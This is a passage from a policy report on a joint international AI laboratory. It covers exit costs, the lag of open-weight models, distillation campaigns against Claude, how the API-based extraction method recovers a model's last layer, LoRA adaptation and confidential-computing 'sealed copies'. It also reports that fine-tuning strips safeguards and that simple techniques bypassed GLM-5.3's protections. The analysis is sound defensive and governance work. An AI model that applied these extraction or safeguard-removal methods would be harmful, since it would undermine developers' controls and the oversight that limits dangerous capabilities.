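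Nobody knows whether the lag will stay this short. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep taking on new and more valuable tasks, which fits the assumption of a steady lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general lag of around three months in October 2025, close to the later figures. Abecassis and colleagues expect that when open-weight models approach the abilities that security agencies worry about, agencies in the leading AI states will press to prevent their release, and the gap could then grow. No such restriction has been imposed so far. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

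A departing member could also fall back further than these measurements suggest if the joint laboratory had given its members models that the public could not use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### What would it cost to switch?

In the model, changing from one AI system to another is instant and free. In practice, if the health ministry that uses the laboratory's API to summarise hospital reports were cut off, it would have to choose a replacement, find computers to run it on, rewrite its instructions for the old model, and check the new summaries for errors. If it had adapted the old model through hosted fine-tuning, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Other ministries would be doing the same, probably with help from the same few contractors.

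Running a large open-weight model is not easy for a small state, because serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The state could instead pay a company to host the model, which might be cheaper than its old service. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on cyber tasks that both solved reliably. Lower running costs would partly make up for the lag, but not for the interruption.

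The interruption could easily cost the state more than the lag it would have avoided by having a copy. Suppose AI services are worth $2 billion a year to the state, and half of them stop for three months while ministries switch. The state would lose $250 million, compared with the $176 million that withholding the weights adds when g is 6.5.

A state that already ran its own copy would avoid most of this. Its services would keep working when it left, and it could move to a newer model when it was ready, running both for a while. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, because a provider cannot change or retire the model that users depend on.

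A government that plans to leave can reduce its switching costs by choosing a replacement, testing it and signing contracts before it announces anything. A member that the laboratory cuts off without warning, perhaps because of a trade dispute with the host, would bear them in full. Switching costs are therefore a weak deterrent against a carefully planned exit, and they do the most damage in a sudden cutoff, which is the case law-abiding members fear.

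### An old copy can still be dangerous

In the model, a copy has no extra value once an open-weight model has overtaken it. That makes sense if the state uses the copy to summarise hospital reports, since a newer model would do this better. It makes less sense for attacks, because a model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so two years later if the hospital has not fixed its software, even if much better models exist by then.

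There is already some evidence that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI had estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

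The laboratory's filters and monitoring would not cover a former member's copy. The laboratory could train the model to refuse dangerous requests before sharing it, but further training can remove such safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning sometimes weakens them accidentally, even when the data is harmless. A former member might therefore make its copy less safe just by adapting it to its own language.

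The exit-loss model leaves out this danger because it counts only the departing state's losses, and an attack could have victims anywhere. If a kept copy raised the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the expected harm would be $200 million, more than withholding the weights adds to the deterrent when g is 6.5. These figures are also invented, and the real probability could be much lower or higher. But a small risk of a very large harm is enough to outweigh the added deterrent at current lags.

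Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could build sophisticated cyber attacks by itself. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to limit such abilities to well-meaning users. If anyone can download a comparable model, refusing a copy to one former member doesn't protect anyone.

Later events partly support this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of trusted defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyber capabilities. Anyone could download the model, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI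 had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The delay was still useful. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once the software's owners have fixed such flaws, an old model is less dangerous, even if attackers have it. Withholding a model with cyber abilities may therefore do some good even if it works for only a few months, but the case for it weakens after that.

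Other abilities may be harder to defend against. If a model could help someone design a biological weapon, countries might need years to prepare vaccines and protective equipment, and a single use could cause a disaster. Developers or governments might keep such models off the open market, as Abecassis and colleagues expect. A former member's copy would then have an ability that no downloadable model matched, possibly for many years. Uren's objection would not apply, and withholding the weights would add more to the deterrent because g would be large.

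A state could also misuse its copy of the weights, or have it stolen, while still a member. For a model with abilities this dangerous, the laboratory would therefore have reason to withhold the weights from every member, even if it expected none to leave.

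## What can a former member keep after the service stops?

After the laboratory cuts off a state, the state still has every answer it saved, such as three years of hospital summaries on its health ministry's servers. The laboratory can therefore take back only part of what hosted access provided, and how much depends on what the state can do with the saved answers.

### What leaves with the state

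A departing state would keep at least six things:

- Stored outputs. Summaries, translations and reports stay useful as documents, although they go out of date.
- Software. A program that the model wrote runs without the model, unless the program itself sends requests to it.
- Discoveries. If the model found a flaw in the power grid's software or a promising drug, the state still knows about it.
- Trained staff. Officials who have learned to write good instructions and spot errors can do the same with another model.
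- Evaluation data. A ministry that has checked thousands of summaries against the original reports can use them to test a replacement.
- Training data. Saved requests and answers can help to train another model.

Most of this should not worry the other members, since they all pay for results and nobody would expect a state to give back a translated law. AI development is the exception. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models and to research new model designs. Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks and to grade and filter training data. Neither company had permission, but a member state with its own AI programme might do the same work openly, and a cutoff would not undo its progress. Wildeford similarly argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*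 that training on another model's answers can give the copier a better start on its later models.

### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. With language models, the process usually has three steps, which Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, set out:

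1. The developer collects prompts, which are requests that exercise the abilities it wants to copy.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. It can discard bad answers afterwards.
3. It fine-tunes the student on the pairs of prompts and answers, so that the student learns to answer similar requests in a similar way.

The student can be an open-weight model that already has broad abilities, so a state would not have to train a model from scratch. The state would still need chips and engineers to train the student further.

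How much the student learns depends partly on what the teacher's output includes. Libon and colleagues say that written-out reasoning is especially useful, because the student learns how to break a problem into steps as well as what to answer. The probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible word also help, since they contain more information than the chosen word alone.

Libon and colleagues distinguish between how many requests someone copying a model can send and how many different prompts they have. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk. A company copying a model may have to invent them, but a state's hospitals, courts and tax offices produce real ones every day.

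Distillation copies some of a model's traits better than others. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of distilling an open model with 70 billion weights into one with 8 billion, using 1,000 requests each. One method trained the student on the teacher's full answers, and another used only the part of each answer that solved the task. Both students averaged about 61% accuracy across six tests, but the second wrote much less like the teacher. By contrast, according to ziyunli's *AI-assisted annotations*, Gudibande et al. warned in 2023 that distilled models copied their teacher's style without gaining its underlying ability, and that they barely closed the gap on unfamiliar tasks.

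More requests did not reliably help either. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 10,000, two of the four methods they tested produced less accurate student models. These experiments were small, though, and are weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could do with millions of answers.

Narrow services may be easier to copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers cheaply trained models that closely imitated OpenAI's and Cohere's commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare documents. A former member could probably replace a document search service this way, but would find it harder to replace the model's skill at long, unfamiliar tasks.

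For general models, Anthropic found in its own research that when a model is trained on a teacher model's answers, the gains in reasoning extend to subjects those answers hardly mention, and include dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

### How much copying have developers found?

OpenAI has been drawing attention to unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and its answer. Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures:

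| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | No figure |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day period |
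| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | No figure |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 |

Three American security agencies made a similar accusation that month. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

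All of these figures come from the American side. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

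It is also unclear how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried and suggests that they thought the copying was worth the money.

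Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek had Claude answer real customers' questions and kept answers for training. A member state could build a similar collection by saving its ministries' correspondence with the model. It would not have to send any requests for the purpose of copying, and it might not decide to train a student model on the collection until after it had left the laboratory.

### Can an API give away the weights themselves?

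Distillation produces a different model that behaves somewhat like the original. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an API could also leak some of the actual weights.

Their method uses the last layer of a language model. Before the model picks a word fragment, it has an internal list x of h numbers, where h is called the width of the model. It multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get a list z, with one score for each of the l fragments in its vocabulary:

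z = W · x

The vocabulary is much larger than the width, h. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, h is 2,048, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. If someone collects the scores for many different prompts, the first 2,048 lists each add something new, and later ones are only combinations of earlier ones. They can therefore find the width by counting the lists that add something new. They can also recover W from the same lists, except for an unknown h × h table that mixes its columns.

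Commercial APIs did not show all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the top few fragments and let users raise or lower the score of a chosen fragment. The researchers could work out the remaining scores from this. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two of its older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also found the width of a version of GPT-3.5 for about $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost about $2,000, but they did not extract it.

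The last layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues also tested the method, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extract weights beyond that layer and no immediate practical use for the layer itself.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and many providers have since restricted access to probabilities. Later research has looked for defences that restrict users less. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a way to disguise the model's width while keeping the quality of its answers. Researchers are still studying what leaks when an API shows only the most likely fragments, as in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026).

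A joint laboratory could avoid the known attack by returning only text, which is all that a hospital or a court needs. A member's safety institute might need deeper access, but this may let a user learn about other parts of the model, as Kembery and colleagues also warn. The laboratory would have to keep this access separate from the state's ordinary accounts and probably provide it on the laboratory's own premises. Distillation is still the larger risk because it requires only ordinary answers.

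### Why is a member state harder to watch than a customer?

To spot distillation, companies look for unusual behaviour. Anthropic's February disclosure lists the signs as a very large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content valuable for training. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise.

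A member state would show most of these signs on a normal working day. If 300,000 public employees each sent ten requests a day, the state would send 3 million, about as many as Alibaba sent at its peak. The health ministry would use the same instructions for every hospital report. When a new ministry joined the service, the state's usage would jump overnight.

Examining single requests does not help much to detect copying either. *DistillGuard* (2026), which tests defences against distillation, says that the API provider cannot distinguish a copying request from a legitimate one. Liu and colleagues found that some detectors recognised prompts that a copying method had generated from templates, but mostly missed natural-looking questions. A state's saved correspondence would consist almost entirely of natural questions, because its officials really wanted the answers.

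The laboratory would have an advantage over a company because it would know who its members are. It would not have to work out who was behind thousands of false accounts, and a state that it caught would have a reputation to lose. The main difficulty would be finding out what a state intends to do with the answers, which the state itself may not have decided yet.

### Logging and the members' privacy

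Detection works best when the laboratory keeps the full text of requests, but members have good reasons to object. The requests that Chinese companies passed on to Claude included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that a user with probable links to China's army wanted to analyse. Anthropic could read this material and described some of it in a public report. A member of a joint laboratory would expect its rivals on the governing board, or the host state's intelligence service, to be just as interested in its requests.

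The laboratory could record less, but it would also notice less:

| What the laboratory records | What it could notice | What the member reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Repeated prompts about the abilities most worth copying | Everything its agencies ask |
| Account, time and length of each request | Sudden rises in volume | Which agencies are busy, and when |
| Only the result of an automatic check | Single requests for hidden reasoning | Little, if the check works as promised |
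| Nothing | Nothing after the request has ended | Nothing, if the laboratory keeps its word |

The method in the second row worked fairly well for Anthropic, which used request metadata to trace campaigns to particular companies and even to individual researchers. It would work less well here, because the laboratory already knows which state sent the requests and expects many of them. The automatic check has a different weakness. It keeps no record of past requests, so it would miss Anthropic's example of a prompt that looks harmless alone and becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive.

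Pooling records from several accounts would help reveal such patterns but would also put more sensitive information in one place. Carlini and colleagues raise this problem with one defence against their own attack, because that defence would need a shared record of all users' requests.

As a compromise, the laboratory could keep full logs of requests from schools and hospitals, after removing patients' names, and give the defence ministry an unlogged quota. That quota would have to be very small, because at 10,000 requests a day the ministry could collect 3.65 million answers in a year, more than Moonshot's total in the February disclosure. A state might also be a member for decades, whereas companies measure campaigns like Moonshot's in weeks or months.

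### What can limits prevent?

A cap on volume can stop a state from quickly copying the newest model just before it leaves. It does much less against slow collection over several years, and a cap low enough to prevent that would also make the service useless for a national health system. Older answers lose value because they come from weaker models, so the laboratory could set a low cap for each new model and raise it as the model ages. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Kembery and Reed suggest something similar for companies. When evidence about risk is unclear, a group would first use a model for a sustained period through a closely monitored API.

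Limiting the detail a model reveals seems more effective. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, and strengthened its defences further in the autumn. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the reduction as a 10- to 100-fold cut in reasoning tokens. A similar cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million to 15 million.

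These defences also affect honest users. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but the company can block legitimate requests and still charge for them. If the rate applies to single requests, a state that sent 3 million a day could have up to 3,000 of them blocked. And because the model's reasoning is summarised, a court that wants to know why it recommended a decision would get only a shortened account.

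Some defences change the answers. Libon and colleagues examined one in which the student lost about 40% of its accuracy and the teacher lost about 20%. Simple clean-up of the collected answers then restored some of the student's accuracy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the reasoning but keeps the answer correct, which is much better for users. When Liu and colleagues tested this approach, it weakened students more consistently than the alternatives did, but the effect was modest.

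The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A company can do this to a fraudulent account without much regret. If a joint laboratory did it to a member by mistake, the altered answers might put errors into hospital summaries, and other members who found out would wonder whether their own answers had been altered.

The treaty could also forbid members to train models on the laboratory's outputs. The laboratory could punish a violation by ending the state's access, but this would deter only a state that wanted to remain a member, not one that had already left. The laboratory might also be unable to prove a violation. Ma and colleagues report that they can place a hidden signature in a model's reasoning and reliably detect it in a student model trained on that reasoning, but the signatures from the three methods that Liu and colleagues tested often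 could not be detected after training.

Bans on particular subjects have had some success. Z.ai tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but, according to Anthropic, gave up because of the safeguards and turned to models with weaker ones. But Anthropic's research suggests that better reasoning also improves dangerous abilities that the copied answers barely mention. If so, a member that trained its own model on answers about accounting or software could also make that model more useful for an attack. For a model with very dangerous abilities, the laboratory would have to limit ordinary requests as well, or give members a less capable model for everyday work.

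## Can a member adapt a model it does not hold?

A general model may need further training before a state's courts or hospitals can rely on it, because it writes the national language clumsily or knows foreign law better than local law. With hosted access, the laboratory can do this training on its own computers and serve the adapted model to that state alone. This covers much of what governments want. But the state can't run the adapted model outside the laboratory, and some of its data may be too secret to send there.

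### What do states want to change?

Ukraine is building a national language model, Siaivo, by adapting an existing one. According to Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*, a Ukrainian news report from June 2026, the government wants the model to speed up official decisions, improve public services, and understand the country's language, history, law and wartime conditions. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that the developers are collecting texts from about 90 institutions, and that the state archives alone have supplied over ten terabytes. Planned uses include a tool for analysing legislation and an assistant for schools.

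Siaivo is built on Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. According to Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*, the digital ministry chose it based on how well a model already handled Ukrainian and how far the developers could control its training. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Ukraine's acting digital minister, added a political reason in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), writing that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".

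Ukraine also uses a hosted model. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026) reports that the assistant in the government's Diia app runs on Google's Gemini, which is available only over a network. The ministry removes personal data from each query because it doesn't control the model, and it calls Gemini an interim solution. Removing personal data works for a question about a business licence, but an intelligence agency that wants a model to learn its case files can't take the names out first.

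Having the weights has not made the work quick. The developers first planned to release Siaivo by December 2025, but the schedule announced in August 2026 put the public test in January 2027. They trained a small version with 4 billion weights as practice for the more expensive large one. They also needed outside computing power. StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google's Gemma Framework* says that the initial training would use Google's computers, although according to Total Telecom sensitive national data would stay in Ukraine.

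An adapted model can also lose its advantage when a better general model comes out. In August 2026 the ministry started ranking models by their ability in Ukrainian, and InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) describes the first results. Models adapted for Ukrainian were near the top and did especially well at translation. Google's ordinary Gemma 4 ranked next to them and was among the best at following instructions and solving logic problems.

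In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most states don't need to train a frontier model. Adapting open models for national languages, legal systems, agriculture and health would give them "most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost". He gives no figures for this, and it is easier to believe for farming advice than for cyber defence, where being a few months behind the frontier can matter. If he is right, a joint laboratory has less leverage over its members, because a state could get most of what it wants from a model that nobody can withdraw.

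### How does hosted fine-tuning work?

Suppose that a member's supreme court wants the laboratory's model to summarise rulings in the style its judges use. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Data. The court uploads 20,000 rulings, each with a summary that a judge has approved. It keeps back another 1,000 for testing.
2. Training. The laboratory's computers train the model further on the rulings and their approved summaries. The court chooses the settings but need not have access to the machines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, works this way with its Nova models. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* explains that customers can't log in to the training machine, even to check its memory use.
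3. Evaluation. The adapted model summarises the 1,000 rulings it has not seen, and judges grade the results. The laboratory runs its own safety tests.
4. Service. The laboratory stores the adapted version and links it to the court's account. The court's requests go to this version, while other members continue to use the ordinary model.

Training could change every weight in the model, but the laboratory would then have to store and run another full-size model for each customer. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter to correct them. For each table of weights W that it adapts, the new table is:

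W' = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. B has 8,192 rows but only 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table of corrections with the same shape as W, but the laboratory only has to train and store B and A. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter for W has 262,144, or 0.39% as many as W itself.

The 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections and costs more memory and computing. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives rough advice on which rank to use:

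| Rank | Numbers in the adapter for one such table | Share of the original | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 262,144 | 0.39% | Small sets of examples; reinforcement learning |
| 32 | 524,288 | 0.78% | Default on one commercial service |
| 64 | 1,048,576 | 1.56% | Large sets of examples |
| 128 | 2,097,152 | 3.13% | Large sets of examples |

Reinforcement learning here means training in which the model tries a task and gets a score, instead of copying approved answers.

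The same course material has a rule of thumb for how much an adapter can learn. The whole adapter should contain at least as many numbers as the training answers contain tokens. If a large model had 500 tables of this size, a rank-16 adapter would have 131 million numbers. The court's 20,000 summaries, at 500 tokens each, come to 10 million tokens, well within that limit. A national archive could contain billions of tokens, so a state that wants to teach a model a poorly covered language would probably need deeper training.

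Adapters may also give worse results. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that models trained with LoRA often produce lower-quality output than fully fine-tuned ones, but that the American company Thinking Machines Lab has described a version of LoRA with similar quality. The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in that result.

### What is an adapter worth after the state leaves?

The laboratory could let a departing state download its adapter without giving away the model. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 502*, a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, takes up only 146 megabytes. Its settings file names the model it belongs to, and the user has to load that model before attaching the adapter.

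The adapter is useless without the laboratory's model because it contains only corrections to that model's weights. If one weight in the laboratory's model is 0.30 and the adapter adds 0.02, the result is 0.32. In another model, the weight in the same position might be −1.10 and have a different function, so adding 0.02 would not have the intended effect. The other model's tables of weights might also be a different size.

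Adaptation therefore adds to the work of leaving, but by less than the adaptation itself took. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each of the 20,000 summaries, preparing the data took 5,000 hours. The court keeps that data after exit and can use it to fine-tune an open-weight model. Grading the new model's answers on the 1,000 test rulings, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or 3% of the time spent preparing the data. The state would also pay for computing and engineers.

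If a government had 200 public bodies, each with an adapter like the court's, they would together need over 33,000 hours of expert checking at about the same time, which is a year's work for roughly 19 people. Some might also have lost the original data, or never kept a copy outside the laboratory. A member can greatly reduce its dependence by keeping its examples, test questions and a record of its training settings on its own computers.

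A state can lose its adapted models even if it has no dispute with the laboratory that hosts them. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that OpenAI would withdraw customers' fine-tuned versions along with the old models, and that the window for retraining would close on January 6. A joint laboratory would also want to retire old models, because each one takes up chips. Members with many adapters would want it to keep the old base model running long enough for them to retrain and test their adapters.

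### What do current training services allow?

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service gives customers a lot of control over training. The customer writes the training program as if for a single processor, and the company runs it across many chips. The company's documentation page *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to download the trained weights for use elsewhere, either as just the adapter or merged with the base model into one complete model.

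This freedom applies mainly to models that were already public. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) let customers download the weights of certain open models and of their own modified versions. The terms exclude the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The company keeps ownership of those models but does not claim ownership of a customer's changes to them. Even so, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that anyone can download the full weights of the company's first model, Inkling.

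Under these terms, ownership also gives the customer little protection if the service ends. The company may suspend or terminate access at any time without notice. It then tries to keep the customer's data and downloadable weights available for 30 days, unless it ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. A joint laboratory with similar terms could deny those 30 days to a state it accused of a violation, even if the state disputed the accusation.

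Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers access to more of the training process but keeps the resulting models on Amazon's computers. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes access to checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. A customer with a large body of text can add it at an early stage, when the model learns new subjects most easily. The customer can also mix in training data that Amazon has selected, so that the model doesn't lose its general skills. A state with an archive in its own language could use this access to teach a model that language.

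The chipmaker GlobalFoundries is a plausible example of an organisation that got a good specialised model without holding the weights. On AWS's product page, it says that its version of Nova 2 Lite, trained on the company's own code, beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code. However, this is a customer's statement in an advertisement, and Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model.

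The same page promises that "Every model you build stays yours", but this doesn't seem to include moving a Nova model off AWS. AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* says that models trained with one type of reinforcement learning "cannot be downloaded, exported, or viewed directly". Other Nova training jobs also put their results in storage that AWS manages, and AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* says that customers can't encrypt them there with their own keys. Customers can run the models on AWS's services, but Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, notes that the documentation for Nova Forge describes no way to export the weights.

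| Service | How deep the training goes | Can the customer take the weights away? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker, with listed open-weight models | Fine-tuning with the customer's own training program | Yes, as an adapter or a complete model |
| Tinker, with the company's own models | Fine-tuning | Not from the service, unless the company agrees; Inkling's weights are public anyway |
| Nova Forge, with Nova models | From early checkpoints to the final stages | AWS describes no way to do so |

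Neither company has a standard offer that lets customers take away the weights of a closed model. A joint laboratory that followed their example could offer very deep training on its best model, as Nova Forge does, and still end a former member's access to the resulting model.

### What would stay out of a member's reach?

Even a model adapted as deeply as Nova Forge allows works only while the member is connected to the laboratory. A warship keeping radio silence could not use it, and neither could a hospital whose network cable has been cut. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Extra data centres in several countries would make an outage less likely, but a government at war might still want a model that runs on its own computers.

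Some changes require more control over a model than most hosted services allow. Siaivo's developers are adjusting the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the fragments a model processes. A tokenizer that splits Ukrainian words into more pieces than English ones makes the model slower and more expensive to use in Ukrainian. Changing the tokenizer also requires changing the tables that link fragments to the model's internal numbers. A laboratory could do this for a member, but it would then have to maintain a separate version of the model for that member.

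A member may also want to look inside the model, for example to check whether it treats the member's companies worse than those of the host state. Researchers have asked developers for deeper access for several years. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) studies what outside researchers need and recommends research APIs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with white-box access, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues describe, can attack a model more effectively and understand its behaviour better.

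Hosted access could include all of this, at some risk of leaking the weights. But the member would run its tests on the laboratory's machines and, unlike a state with its own copy, would have to trust that the model it inspected was the one its ministries were using. The laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of each version, but this would help only if the member could check the fingerprint on the computers that run the model for its ministries.

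Refusals are another source of conflict. A police unit may need the model to analyse terrorist propaganda, and a cyber defence agency may need it to take apart malware, but a general safety filter might block both tasks. Providers can make exceptions. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, for example, mentions customisable content moderation settings for two older Nova models. With hosted access, though, the provider decides whether to grant an exception, and a state would have to explain to a foreign institution why its agency needs one.

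Classified data is probably the hardest case. The text of a query passes through the laboratory's computers once, but training examples may stay there for weeks and leave traces in the adapted weights. Someone with access to the adapted model could try to get it to repeat those examples. A contract can forbid the laboratory to look at the data, and Thinking Machines Lab promises in its terms not to use customers' data to improve its own technology. But an intelligence agency would want a technical guarantee, perhaps from hardware that hides the data from the laboratory, or it would not send the data at all.

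Most of these limits would not apply to the licensed entities in Belfield's plan, which would hold the weights and fine-tune them inside each member state.

### Why would the laboratory restrict fine-tuning?

The laboratory could reply that unrestricted fine-tuning would let members remove the model's safeguards or, as Tse and colleagues warn, weaken them by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard tests often miss such accidental damage. A court that fine-tuned its own copy on criminal cases might end up with a model that gives advice on committing crimes, without anyone noticing.

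With hosted fine-tuning, the laboratory can inspect the training data, test the adapted model and refuse to serve it. It can also put filters around the model, and further training doesn't remove them. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers that may check the inputs and outputs of customers' own models. If they find a possible violation and the customer doesn't cooperate, AWS may suspend access. Confidentiality would matter to a government, and the company says that no person reads the text and that the service doesn't store it.

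The argument for restricting fine-tuning, like the argument for withholding the weights, is strongest for a model with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has. Refusing members unrestricted fine-tuning of a weaker model would annoy them without making them much safer.

The safety checks also conflict with secrecy. To tell whether a cyber defence agency is training a model to find malware or to write it, the laboratory would want to see the training examples, which the agency may not be able to show. The laboratory could test only the finished model, but Özcan and colleagues' warning about tests applies here too. The member would also have to let the laboratory question a model that had learned its secrets.

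A laboratory could avoid some of this by offering two models. Members would get the weights of a smaller one for classified or offline work, and hosted fine-tuning of the best one for everything else. Companies already do something similar. Google keeps Gemini on its servers and lets people download Gemma, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026, while keeping Nova closed. Amazon (2026) says customers had told it that open weights put them in control, whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it. If a member left the laboratory, its defence ministry could keep using the smaller model with all its adaptations, while its courts and hospitals would have to adapt a replacement for the hosted one.

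## Where could the weights be kept so that no single state controls them?

The laboratory can fairly easily keep stored weights out of any one state's hands by encrypting them, since nobody who takes the disk can read them without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to answer a request, because the calculation needs full access to them, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. That computer is in some country, and the country's government can send soldiers into the building even if it has signed a treaty against doing so.

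The members can limit what soldiers would gain by seizing the building where the weights are kept. They could use chips that hide the weights from whoever holds the building, divide the key to the weights among several governments, give each founding state a way to stop the machines, or put the computers in a neutral country. These measures guard against different risks, so a laboratory would probably need more than one.

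### How does a sealed copy work?

A sealed copy runs on a member's territory, but the member cannot read the weights. This protection relies on confidential computing, in which a chip closes off part of its memory to everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip encrypts this memory with a key that the machine's owner never has. On recent servers, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection also covers the AI chips and the links between them.

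NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has published a design for running closed models on a customer's premises in this way. If the laboratory used something similar to send a sealed copy to a member's interior ministry, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Delivery. The laboratory sends the encrypted weights and the program that runs them. The ministry can copy the file as often as it likes, but it has no key.
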